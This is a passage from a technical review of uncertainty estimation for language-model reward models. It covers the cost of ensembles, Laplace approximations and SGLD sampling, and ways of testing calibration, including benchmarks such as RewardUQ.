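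Tuning on familiar data can also select a worse detector of unfamiliar inputs. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues compared a validation search with their own estimate, which they compute before fine-tuning from how the pretrained network's errors on different examples are correlated. The validation search gave a better likelihood on four text-classification tasks, by 0.03 to 0.09 nats. On the three sentiment tasks, however, models that used the estimate were better at distinguishing news articles from the reviews they were trained on in 30 of 34 runs. On the fourth task, classifying news, the validation search was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar text. To use the estimate on a reward model, a developer would first have to fit a head, because the method needs initial predictions.

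*RewardUQ* searched over settings for reward models and accepted only those whose confidence bounds had a calibration error below 0.01 on held-out comparisons from the training source. On RewardBench, the error was usually below 0.04, but it was much higher for the ensemble of small heads on a general-purpose network with 32 billion weights. A validation set chosen to differ from the training data would help catch such failures, but only for the kinds of response it contains. As the policy changes, the developer has to add new comparisons of its responses and recheck the prior width.

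## What sampling costs at the scale of billions of parameters

A developer who uses held-out comparisons to choose the prior's width has to draw a new set of posterior samples for each width. Each set takes little time for a linear head, but even one set takes a lot of computation for all the weights of a large reward model. Sampling at reference quality is infeasible at that size, since the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiment on a small image classifier used as much computation as 60 million passes through the data. A realistic estimate of the resources needed has to include producing the samples, storing them and running each one on every response to be scored.

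### A budget for thirty samples

A reward model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so thirty samples of all its weights need 480 GB. The *RewardUQ* experiments ran on a machine whose four GPUs had 378 GB of memory in total, too little to hold all thirty at once. Thirty LoRA adapters with 40 million weights each need only 2.4 GB, plus 16 GB for the network they share.

Adapters don't reduce the computation needed to score responses, because thirty adapters require thirty forward passes per response, just as thirty full networks do. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes adding a trained adapter into the frozen weight matrices once, after which the reward model runs like an ordinary one. This removes the small overhead of a single adapter, but merging thirty adapters this way requires thirty full copies of the network.

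Ensemble members can share a forward pass only if they share a frozen network. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) gives the size of an ensemble of k linear heads as M + kL, where M is the number of weights in the shared network and L is the number in each head. If the network has 8 billion weights and its embedding has 4,096 numbers, thirty heads add about 123,000 weights.

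A compromise is to put adapters only in the network's later layers. With adapters in the last eight of 32 layers, the first 24 layers run once and the last eight run thirty times, which equals 8.25 full passes instead of thirty. However, the members then share any mistakes that the first 24 layers make.

Training compute can also be measured in scored responses. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, and a comparison has two responses, so training on one comparison takes about as much compute as scoring six responses. One pass over 75,000 comparisons therefore takes about as much as scoring 450,000 responses. Best-of-16 on 30,000 prompts scores 480,000, so a heavily used ensemble soon uses more compute for scoring than it did for training.

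A standard deviation estimated from thirty samples has a sampling error of about 13%, compared with 23% for ten. If the larger error is acceptable, using ten samples reduces storage to 160 GB and cuts the compute needed for scoring by two thirds.

Memory also limits sampling. A preconditioned, localised chain stores the current weights, the gradient and the preconditioner at four bytes per weight each, plus the trained weights it stays close to at two bytes each. The total is 14 bytes per sampled weight, or 112 GB for the full network and 0.6 GB for an adapter, not counting the frozen network and the intermediate results of each pass.

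### The methods side by side

The table applies this arithmetic to an 8-billion-weight reward model with 75,000 comparisons and thirty ensemble members or samples. The unit of computation is one full training run, with a single pass through the data. Training an adapter takes about two thirds as much computation because it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. The figures for heads assume the frozen network already exists, and the SGLD figures assume 12,000 steps with batches of 16 after an initial training run.

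| Method | Computation to produce (training runs) | Storage besides any shared network | Passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of full networks | 30 | 480 GB | 30 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 20 | 2.4 GB | 30 |
| Ensemble of two-layer heads | 0.3 | 0.03 GB | 1 |
| Laplace, linear head | 0.3 | 0.07 GB | 1 |
| Laplace, adapter, diagonal curvature | 1.3 | 0.24 GB | About 2 |
| SGLD, all weights | 3.6 | 480 GB | 30 |
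| SGLD, adapter | 2.4 | 2.4 GB | 30 |
| SGLD, two-layer head | 0.3 | 0.03 GB | 1 |

Running SGLD on all the weights takes much less compute than thirty training runs because it uses short chains that start at a trained solution. The samples therefore explore much less than thirty separate runs would, and longer chains take proportionally more compute. SGLD also doesn't reduce storage or the compute needed for scoring. In practice, the last column often determines the choice of method. *RewardUQ* tested heads on networks with up to 32 billion weights but stopped at 4 billion for adapter ensembles and dropout because of the compute they required.

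The Laplace row for adapters assumes a diagonal approximation, which ignores all correlations between weights. EK-FAC, a more detailed alternative, describes each layer's curvature with two smaller matrices. The time to decompose them grows with the cube of the layer's width.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* compares EK-FAC with SGLD on a different task, estimating how much each training example affects the loss on others. On the largest models from Pythia, a family of open language models, SGLD was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of memory. On image classifiers with about 2 million weights, EK-FAC was around five times faster.

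The researchers did not check whether the faster method was also accurate on the large models, because retraining those models to get the right answers for comparison would have taken too much compute. On a language model with 14 million weights, which they could retrain, SGLD was less accurate than EK-FAC. They attributed this to the difficulty of sampling language models.

### SGLD on a reward model with 9 billion weights

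In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) ran SGLD on a reward model built from Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B. They mention no restriction to particular layers, so the chains presumably moved all 9 billion weights. They first trained the reward model for one pass over Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public collection of comparisons. They sampled with 74,508 pairs, after removing 2,504 whose two responses became identical after truncation.

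Four chains started from the trained weights, θ*. Each ran for 3,000 steps with batches of 16 comparisons, and every 30th step supplied a draw, giving 100 draws per chain. Together, the chains made 12,000 updates and processed 192,000 comparisons, or about 2.6 passes through the data.

The chains did not target the ordinary posterior. They targeted a localised posterior:

p(θ) ∝ exp( −nβ · ℓ(θ) − (γ/2) · ‖θ − θ*‖² )

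Here ℓ is the average loss over the n comparisons, β is the inverse of the temperature, and γ is the localisation strength, which determines how strongly the chain is pulled back towards θ*. Wang and colleagues localise because the full posterior may cover many basins, and they wanted to study the one that training had found. They set nβ to 300 and γ to 50,000.

The sampler divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient plus a constant, 0.1. For a network this large, the constant probably matters more than the gradient. If the whole gradient has a norm of 10, a typical entry is about 0.0001, so nearly every weight's step is multiplied by about ten. The sampler then behaves much like plain SGLD.

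At that step size, the localisation term moves a weight 2.5% of the way back to its trained value at every step. If the data barely constrain a weight, its correlation with its earlier position decays over about 40 steps. Draws 30 steps apart have a correlation of 0.47, so the 400 draws estimate a spread about as precisely as 250 independent ones would. This decay is very fast for a network with 9 billion weights, and it depends on the strong localisation. With γ = 1, which would allow each weight a standard deviation of 1, it would take about 2 million steps.

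### Most of the computation went into scoring

The sampling and scoring together took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. Wang and colleagues don't break down this total, but their settings allow an estimate. They needed the loss on all 74,508 training pairs at each of 400 draws, which meant scoring about 30 million pairs, or 60 million responses. Scoring the benchmark responses adds about 3 million. The 12,000 updates took about as much compute as scoring 1.2 million responses.

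The updates therefore made up about 2% of the computation, or roughly 40 of the 2,000 hours. The actual time may be a few times higher, since small batches tend to use graphics processors inefficiently. Either way, producing only the thirty sampled reward models would take far less than 2,000 hours.

*Bayesian Influence Functions* identifies the same bottleneck, and its method also avoids storing the sampled weights. At each draw, it records only each example's loss. For the 9-billion-weight model, this record would take up about 140 MB, compared with 7.2 TB for 400 saved copies of the weights.

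A developer can use the same method whenever the responses already exist, for example to compute error bars for a fixed dataset. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new responses and the sampled weights must be available to score them.

### Why these draws are not samples from the Bayesian posterior

At a temperature of 1, nβ would equal the number of comparisons, 74,508. Setting nβ to 300 raises the temperature to about 250, which weights the data as if there were only 300 comparisons. The localisation term narrows the distribution again, because on its own it would give each weight a standard deviation of 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045.

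Adding a second weight to the one-weight example shows the combined effect of these two settings. Suppose all 74,508 comparisons give information about the first weight, with labellers preferring the worked example 70% of the time, and none give information about the second. Both weights have a prior standard deviation of 1.

| Distribution | Tested weight | Untested weight |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | ± 0.008 | ± 1 |
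| Hot posterior, nβ = 300 | ± 0.125 | ± 1 |
| Hot and localised, γ = 50,000 | ± 0.0045 | ± 0.0045 |

In the Bayesian posterior, the untested weight is 125 times more uncertain than the tested one. In the localised version, the two have nearly the same spread, so the samples no longer show which weight the data have determined.

In real networks, the loss curves far more sharply in some directions than it does in this example. With these settings, the data constrain a direction more than the localisation term does only if the average loss has a curvature above about 167 (50,000/300). At a temperature of 1, the threshold would be 0.7. Nobody has published this reward model's curvatures, but most directions in large networks are nearly flat.

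If localisation dominates, the standard deviation of a reward margin across the draws is roughly 0.0045 times the norm of the margin's gradient with respect to the weights. This measures how sensitive the margin is to small random changes in the weights, regardless of what data the model has seen. If the margin is nearly linear over that range, a developer could get the same number from a single gradient, without running a chain.

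A standard deviation of 0.0045 is small, but fine-tuning probably moved the weights even less. The learning rate peaked at 0.000002 and training took about 1,200 steps, so an optimiser like AdamW would have moved a typical weight by no more than about 0.001. Random changes to the weights affect a network's output less than coordinated changes of the same size, so the draws may still work well as reward models.

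Removing the two distortions would take much more sampling time. Lowering the temperature to 1 makes the sharpest directions about 250 times sharper, so if they already limit the step size, the step has to shrink by the same factor. The run would then need 3 million updates instead of 12,000, and about 10,000 hours instead of 40. Weakening the localisation would lengthen the run further, because the sampler would have to cover a wider range of values for the untested weights.

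According to *Bayesian Influence Functions*, there is also no rigorous understanding yet of how to set the temperature and localisation strength, which are part of the definition of the distribution being studied.

### What Wang and colleagues used the samples for

Wang and colleagues wanted to stop the reward model from favouring long and heavily formatted answers, not to estimate uncertainty. They measured this bias with RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect response written in three styles, from short to long with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons and the plainer one in the Hard comparisons.

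Their method, patterning, reweights the training pairs:

1. At each draw, compute the loss on every training pair and the average loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons.
2. Compute the covariance across draws between each pair's loss and each of the three averages. If a pair's loss tends to be low in the same draws as the Hard loss, giving that pair more weight should reduce the Hard loss.
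3. Solve for the smallest set of weight changes that would lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss by chosen amounts.
4. Retrain the reward model on the reweighted pairs. If a pair's weight comes out negative, swap its labels.

Over five seeds, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 percentage points, from 42.4% to 56.6%. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons fell by 14.0 points, which left the overall score almost unchanged. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

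The result is still good evidence that the draws contain information about the training data. Reweighting by length alone, at a similar strength, overshot the target and lowered RewardBench 2 scores much more. The weights also exposed a specific fault. Accuracy on Easy comparisons about harmless but alarming-sounding questions had fallen by 44 points, and the researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. Resetting those pairs to their normal weight reduced the drop to 13 points.

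None of this tests calibration. Patterning uses the direction in which losses vary together, and the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention separately, so draws spread ten times too widely could have led to much the same reweighting. But an error bar depends on the size of the spread, which the high temperature and the localisation term change.

Training weights computed by sampling one model can be reused for others, so the sampling doesn't have to be repeated for each. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and by 13.6 points on the 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Error bars can't be reused this way because they describe what one particular model has failed to learn.

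### Testing local samplers against known answers

There is little theoretical assurance that SGLD samples from the right distribution, even for the localised posterior, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that the usual guarantees don't apply because many of them require the slope of the log-posterior to change at a bounded rate everywhere, and networks that multiply weights together break this condition.

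A LoRA adapter also violates the assumption that curvature is bounded. If each factor has a single weight, a and b, and the margin is ab, the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to b is a²/4 at b = 0, which grows without limit as a increases.

Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested samplers on deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have worked out part of the answer. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in a row, so they can compute only linear functions. Many combinations of matrices give the same product, so the loss has flat, curved valleys like those of practical networks.

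The known quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how fast the volume of good weights near a minimum grows as the tolerated excess loss, e, increases slightly. The volume is roughly proportional to e^λ. For two weights a and b with loss a² + b², the good region is a disc of area πe, so λ = 1. If the loss is a², the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √e, so λ = ½. In simple cases like these, λ is half the number of weights that the loss constrains.

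Posterior samples provide an estimate of it:

λ ≈ nβ · (average loss over the samples − loss at the minimum)

Each constrained weight adds ½ to this estimate of λ if the samples have the right spread. The estimate is too high if the samples spread too widely and too low if they spread too little.

The main tests used 100 networks in each of four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights. These tests covered the most degenerate minima, where the valleys are flattest. Smaller tests, on networks with up to about 10,000 weights, also covered more typical minima. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps with batches of 500, and the researchers discarded the first 90% of the steps.

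The comparison included plain SGLD, two preconditioned versions (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD) and two samplers with momentum. Every sampler got the average right at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs had numerical failures at the step sizes where it did so. The preconditioned versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. Their advantage was clearest at 1 million and 10 million weights, and smaller at 100 million.

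Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD, the version Wang and colleagues used, partly because its failures are easy to spot. When the step is too large, its loss spikes and its estimates become absurd, whereas AdamSGLD gets worse gradually without obvious signs. On a small language model for which the correct value isn't known, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent estimates over the course of training, but plain SGLD did not.

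The samplers ranked differently in the smaller tests. Both preconditioned samplers systematically overestimated λ at typical minima, and the researchers have no explanation for this. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The momentum samplers did best overall at this size. No one knows whether the preconditioned samplers' bias persists in larger networks, because computing the true λ for typical minima is infeasible there.

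The benchmark gives only indirect support for sampling a reward model with 9 billion weights. Its largest networks were about 90 times smaller, its chains were 17 times longer, and its localisation strength was 1 instead of 50,000. It also tests only the average loss over the samples. Two samplers could give the same λ but different spreads in the reward of an unfamiliar response, and that spread is what an error bar is meant to show.

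## Testing calibration, and what direct comparisons found

The benchmark of Langevin samplers on deep linear networks checked only the average loss over the samples. A developer who wants error bars has to compare the reward model's predictions with new labels. The same test works for ensembles, Laplace approximations and Langevin samples, because all three give an average preference probability and a spread.

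### A test in seven steps

1. Hold out comparisons by prompt, so that no test prompt appears in the training data. Keep one part for fitting corrections and another for the final test.
2. Enter each pair in both orders, A against B and B against A.
3. Sort the predicted probabilities into bins, and plot each bin's average prediction against how often the response won.
4. Do the same with the lower and upper bounds on the probability.
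5. Check whether the reward model makes more mistakes on the pairs with higher uncertainty.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on data unlike the training set, such as another language or another model's responses.
7. Repeat them on responses from a policy after optimisation against the reward model.

Splitting by prompt matters because comparisons with the same prompt often share a response. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) test reward models on 22,561 pairs whose prompts were not in the training data. When they rescale a model's rewards, they fit the scaling factor on one set of prompts and evaluate it on another.

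*Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) has a less reliable test, because its image reward model had trained on the test pairs. The model outputs a variance, and keeping only the half of the pairs with the lowest variance raised accuracy from 79.4% to 90.1%, which implies 68.7% on the other half. As the paper acknowledges, the result is weak evidence about new pairs.

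The second step prevents the common mistake of testing only the listed order. Preference files usually list the winner first, so the label is always 1. Suppose a model gives its favourite a probability of 0.8 on every pair and is right 80% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but with only the listed order it gets an ECE of 0.32, because every label is 1 while its predictions are 0.8 or 0.2. With both orders, the ECE is zero. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) uses an equivalent method, comparing the favoured response's probability with how often it wins.

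### What ECE and bound tests miss

A constant prediction of 0.5 also has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE should be reported with a second measure, such as the Brier score or negative log-likelihood. The constant prediction has a Brier score of 0.25 and a negative log-likelihood of 0.69. If a reward model does worse than this, its probabilities are less useful than a constant 0.5, even if it usually picks the right response.

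Small test sets inflate ECE. If predictions are spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model typically has an ECE of about 0.02 on 1,000 pairs and 0.07 on 100. Differences of 0.01 between methods therefore mean little on a test set of 1,000 pairs. Resampling whole prompts, rather than individual pairs, gives a reasonable estimate of the error in a measured difference.

*RewardUQ* measures the calibration of bounds with the expected bound calibration error (EBCE). It sorts pairs into bins by their lower bound and averages how far the bound exceeds the observed win frequency, counting bins where it doesn't as zero. Upper bounds give the same EBCE when each pair is included in both orders.

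Bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair are never wrong, so their EBCE is zero. A model with no error bars, where both bounds equal the prediction, can also score well. Its EBCE is exactly half its ECE, since every bin where the prediction is too high has a mirror image where it is too low. With an ECE of 0.018, such a model would get an EBCE of 0.009, below the 0.01 limit that *RewardUQ* set when choosing its settings. A developer therefore also needs to know the average width of the bounds and whether they are wider where the errors are larger.

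### One label per pair is too few

If a reward model gives response A a 0.6 probability of being preferred and a labeller picks A, the true preference rate could be 0.6 or 0.95. Results from many pairs can show that predictions of 0.6 are right on average, but not how far off individual predictions are.

Even one person's label is noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

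A second label for each pair makes a test of the spread possible. If the probability of preferring A is p, two independent labellers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The three models in the first section's example put A's probability at 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27, which average 0.59. The chances that two labels agree under these models are 0.79, 0.53 and 0.61, which average 0.64. If all three models had given 0.59, the chance would be only 0.52. Suppose a developer collects two labels for each of 150 pairs like this one. Agreement near 64% would support the ensemble's spread, agreement near 52% would mean the spread is too wide, and agreement well above 64% would mean it is too narrow.

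Half the amount by which agreement exceeds 52% also estimates the mean squared error of the averaged prediction against the true preference rate. At 64% agreement, this error is about 0.06, so predictions are typically off by about 0.25. The method assumes that the averaged probabilities have already passed the ordinary calibration test and that the labellers judge independently.

With more labels per pair, the predicted probability can be compared directly with the share of labellers who preferred A. With k labels, the expected squared error of that share is at most 1/(4k), so even ten labels can leave a typical error of 0.16. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the same bound for a different kind of ensemble, whose members represent different annotators and are meant to split their votes as people do. Disagreement in such an ensemble therefore reflects differences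 in taste rather than epistemic uncertainty.

Collapsing several labels into a majority vote makes calibration harder to test. If 70% of people prefer A, the majority of five labellers will prefer A about 84% of the time, so a model that correctly gives 0.70 looks underconfident. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that measuring calibration against the majority is unsound for this reason. They propose comparing the model with people on each item, using how often people choose each answer, how they rank the answers and how much they disagree.

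Averaging over people can also hide errors. If half of the labellers always prefer the longer answer and the other half the shorter one, a prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for the group but wrong for every labeller. *PEBS* (2026) addresses a related problem, that raters use a 0–100 scale differently. It fits a separate scaling factor and offset for each rater, and shrinks these corrections so that raters with few labels don't get extreme ones.

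Few public datasets have enough labels per pair for these tests, so *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, as its main annotator. It allocated 50,000 labels in two ways, with ten labels on each of 5,000 prompts and one on each of 50,000. For a test set with a fixed number of labels, single labels on more pairs are better for measuring ECE, but testing the spread requires repeated labels.

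### Temperature scaling as a baseline

Temperature scaling fits one divisor, T, and adds no forward passes, so a method that takes thirty passes per response ought to do better.

Suppose a reward model is tested on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar pairs, and it gives large margins to half of each kind and small margins to the rest. The best temperature is about 2.

| Pairs | Margin | Probability before scaling | Probability after scaling | How often the favourite wins |
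|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, large margin | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Unfamiliar, large margin | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Familiar, small margin | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Unfamiliar, small margin | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Scaling cuts the ECE from 0.13 to almost zero because two errors cancel within each bin. The model is now underconfident on familiar pairs and still overconfident on unfamiliar ones. In one bin, its scaled confidence of 0.73 is the average of its accuracy on familiar pairs (0.90) and unfamiliar pairs (0.56). In the other, its confidence of 0.62 is the average of 0.70 and 0.54.

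Scaling also leaves the pairs in the same order of confidence. The AUROC, a standard measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Here the AUROC is 0.56 before and after scaling, compared with 0.5 for chance. A model whose confidence accounted for which pairs were unfamiliar could reach 0.67. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes the general rule that, with two options, scaling changes neither the decision nor the ranking.

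For an ensemble, the rule holds exactly if the developer scales the average margin. If the developer instead scales each member's margins and then averages the probabilities, the order of some pairs by confidence can change. But the pairs on which the members' margins differ most stay the same, because the standard deviation of the margins is divided by the same T for every pair.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a more extreme case on medical exam questions. A language model was so overconfident that the best temperature was about 48, which squeezed confidences between 0.5 and 1 into the range 0.50 to 0.62. The paper concludes that better calibration doesn't necessarily help a system decide which questions to decline, but a better ranking does. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that well-calibrated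 language models were not always good at ranking their errors.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes isotonic regression as an alternative to temperature scaling for reward models. It maps scores to win rates with a step function that never decreases, instead of using one scaling factor. With either method, a single global fit can be wrong for both coding and creative writing, say, because they need different corrections. Fitting a temperature for each type of prompt addresses this if there are enough comparisons of each type. Either correction also goes out of date as reinforcement learning changes the policy.

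### Whether uncertainty picks out the errors

In Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, the preference model reads both responses together and returns a margin and an uncertainty in one pass. The uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

where φ is a vector of random features computed from the pair's embedding, Σ is a covariance matrix of the same kind as in the Laplace approximation for a linear head, and λ is a scaling factor. The value starts at 1 and grows for pairs unlike the training data. Xu and colleagues also limit the size of some of the network's weight matrices, a technique called spectral normalisation. It is meant to preserve distances between inputs, so that the network doesn't map an unfamiliar pair onto a familiar one.

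Xu and colleagues sorted the pairs in RewardBench and RM-Bench into ten groups by uncertainty, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose on both. The correlations had p-values below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶, which rule out chance, but with thousands of pairs even a weak correlation gives a tiny p-value. Uncertainty was also higher on the two benchmarks than on HelpSteer2, the source of the training data, including when they grouped pairs by margin size.

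Part of a correlation between spread and errors can come from pairs with small margins. A developer can check for this by comparing pairs with similar average margins. If the pairs with more spread still have more errors, the spread adds information beyond the margin. Grouping pairs by averaged probability wouldn't work, because averaging already moves the pairs with more spread towards 0.5.

Comparisons between methods should also account for differences in accuracy. Pan and colleagues did not do this when they compared UARM with other estimators. Label noise hides some of the relation between uncertainty and error, so Gleave and Irving used a reward model as the labeller.

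### How *RewardUQ* scores a method

*RewardUQ* is the broadest direct comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models. It gives each response an interval, which is its predicted reward plus or minus β times the uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Every pair falls into one of four categories: confident and true (CT), confident and false (CF), unconfident and true, or unconfident and false. A good method has a high CT rate and a low CF rate.

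A ranking score combines the two. With w for the win rate, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly,

RS = CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw)

At α = 0, the score compares only the proportion of correct predictions that are confident with the proportion of incorrect predictions that are confident, so two models with very different accuracy can tie. At α = 1, the score is CT minus CF, which reduces to 2w − 1 for a model with no error bars. The researchers chose α = 0.2 as a compromise.

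The next table applies the formula to four imaginary reward models that all rank 80% of pairs correctly.

| Error bars | CT rate | CF rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, always confident | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Weakly informative | 40% | 4% | 0.37 |
| Informative | 60% | 4% | 0.60 |
| So wide that it is never confident | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Unlike EBCE, the score penalises bounds that are too wide. But the model with no error bars scores higher than the one in the second row, even though the latter avoids four fifths of the confident mistakes. At this accuracy, making more pairs unconfident raises the score only if over 30% of those pairs are ranked incorrectly. In the second row, the share is 16 out of 56, or 29%. The CF rate itself is therefore a better measure for someone who wants to avoid confident mistakes above almost everything else.

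The choice of β also affects which predictions count as confident. The study used β = 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head, so the scores partly depend on this multiplier. Requiring that the two rewards' intervals don't overlap is a strict test. If the rewards have independent errors with standard deviation u, then at β = 2 the margin between them must exceed 4u, which is about 2.8 times the margin's standard deviation.

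### What the comparison found

The study covered four methods: ensembles of small heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random masks on a model trained by DPO, and Bayesian linear heads. It used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork's reward models, which are built on Qwen3 and have up to 8 billion.

The researchers tuned every method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training and 1,000 validation comparisons. They discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01, then chose the remaining setting with the best ranking score. They also trained on two larger sets, from Skywork (77,000 comparisons) and Tulu 3 (273,000). They tested all the trained models on RewardBench and averaged the results over its chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning categories.

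The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The starting network and its size made the biggest difference, and the two methods with frozen features gained most from starting with Skywork's reward models. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose networks, so a different starting network alone might have improved their uncertainty estimates.

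The ranking score improved by less and less as networks grew. Accuracy rose or levelled off with size, and so did the share of confident correct predictions, but confident mistakes declined more slowly. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence in the larger models. The smallest models, by contrast, mostly gave probabilities near 0.5, and their few confident predictions were slightly too confident.

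Calibration was generally reasonable. For the two networks with published calibration plots, Qwen3 0.6B and 4B, ECE was below 0.1 and EBCE below 0.01 with all four methods. Across all networks and training sets, ECE typically stayed below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04. The *RewardUQ* project page states these limits for every configuration, but the ensemble of heads failed on the largest Qwen3 model.

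An ECE just under 0.1 is not especially good, since it means stated probabilities are off by just under ten percentage points on average. The limit during tuning was half that. The benchmark results appear in charts rather than tables, so small differences between methods are hard to judge.

The appendix lists the settings that the search selected. For all six networks tested with dropout, these were the highest learning rate tried, 0.00001, and the lowest DPO regularisation strength tried, 0.01. Because both values are at the edge of the ranges searched, dropout might do better with values outside them.

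The study does not include a Langevin sampler, so the closest scores for one on a language model are still those from question answering. It also deliberately does not optimise a policy, so that the quality of the uncertainty estimates can be judged separately from the effects of reinforcement learning. A Langevin test would be fairly easy to add to the *RewardUQ* code, because each method only has to return a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound.

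### Other benchmarks and several annotators

The closest thing to a calibration test of posterior samples on preference data comes from control tasks, not language. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared five methods of learning a reward from comparisons. PreferenceEKF, which updates a Gaussian with a Kalman filter, and LLMCMC, a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, had the lowest calibration errors. The result is encouraging for samplers in general, but these reward networks lack the billions of pretrained weights that make sampling a language reward model difficult.

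On RewardBench, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 baseline, 10.6% for a model trained to output probabilities over quality grades, and 5.2% for a version with extra training on quality levels. Accuracy also improved, from 69.6% to 81.0% and 90.9%. These calibration errors aren't comparable with those in *RewardUQ*, because they concern predictions of whether a response is bad, normal or good, rather than which of two responses is preferred.

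Fang and colleagues trained reward models on data with several annotators per pair, using either the share of annotators who preferred each response or the majority vote. They also tested their own method, which adds two threshold labels per response. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on RewardBench and PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced the threshold labels in these rows.

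| Training data | Labels | RewardBench, accuracy / Brier | PPE-P, accuracy / Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Share of annotators | 71.7% / 0.209 | 59.3% / 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority vote | 75.9% / 0.194 | 57.1% / 0.295 |
| MultiPref | Share plus thresholds | 80.4% / 0.167 | 58.2% / 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3 | Share of annotators | 79.4% / 0.169 | 60.9% / 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority vote | 77.7% / 0.178 | 60.3% / 0.285 |
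| HelpSteer3 | Share plus thresholds | 83.8% / 0.141 | 61.4% / 0.246 |

On PPE-P, three of the six models have a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than assigning a probability of 0.5 to every pair. The majority-vote model trained on MultiPref is the worst, at 0.295. It would have scored 0.245 if it had assigned a probability of 0.57, its actual accuracy, to the response it ranked higher in each pair. Much of the problem is therefore overconfidence, which temperature scaling on similar data could correct.

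The same model had a better Brier score than its counterpart on RewardBench, probably because most RewardBench pairs have a clearly better response, so confident predictions usually score well. People disagree more about the pairs in PPE-P. A reward model that looks well calibrated on RewardBench may therefore be badly overconfident about ordinary preferences.

When each pair has several labels, testers can also check whether a model identifies responses that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues measured this with an AUROC for distinguishing pairs on which annotators disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards did well. Among those that predicted a mean and variance, the best was trained to match the distribution of annotators' judgements. This tests aleatoric uncertainty, so a good result doesn't show that the model can detect inputs that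 its training data don't cover.

### Testing on the policy's own responses

A reward model can pass every test on fixed datasets and still overrate the responses that optimisation finds. To check for this, a developer can pair responses from the optimised policy with responses from the starting policy, then compare the average predicted probability that the new response wins with how often labellers prefer it. If the reward model predicts 80% and labellers choose the new response 60% of the time, optimisation has exploited an error. With 400 labelled pairs, the observed rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect this 20-point gap. The developer should also sample the highest-scoring responses separately, because an average over all responses can hide errors on them.

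When answers can be checked, a developer can run this test on every response. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B using a language-model judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct as the reward. An answer key hidden from the judge showed which of the 25,600 responses in each run were correct. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy did not learn to inflate it. The judge's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.956.

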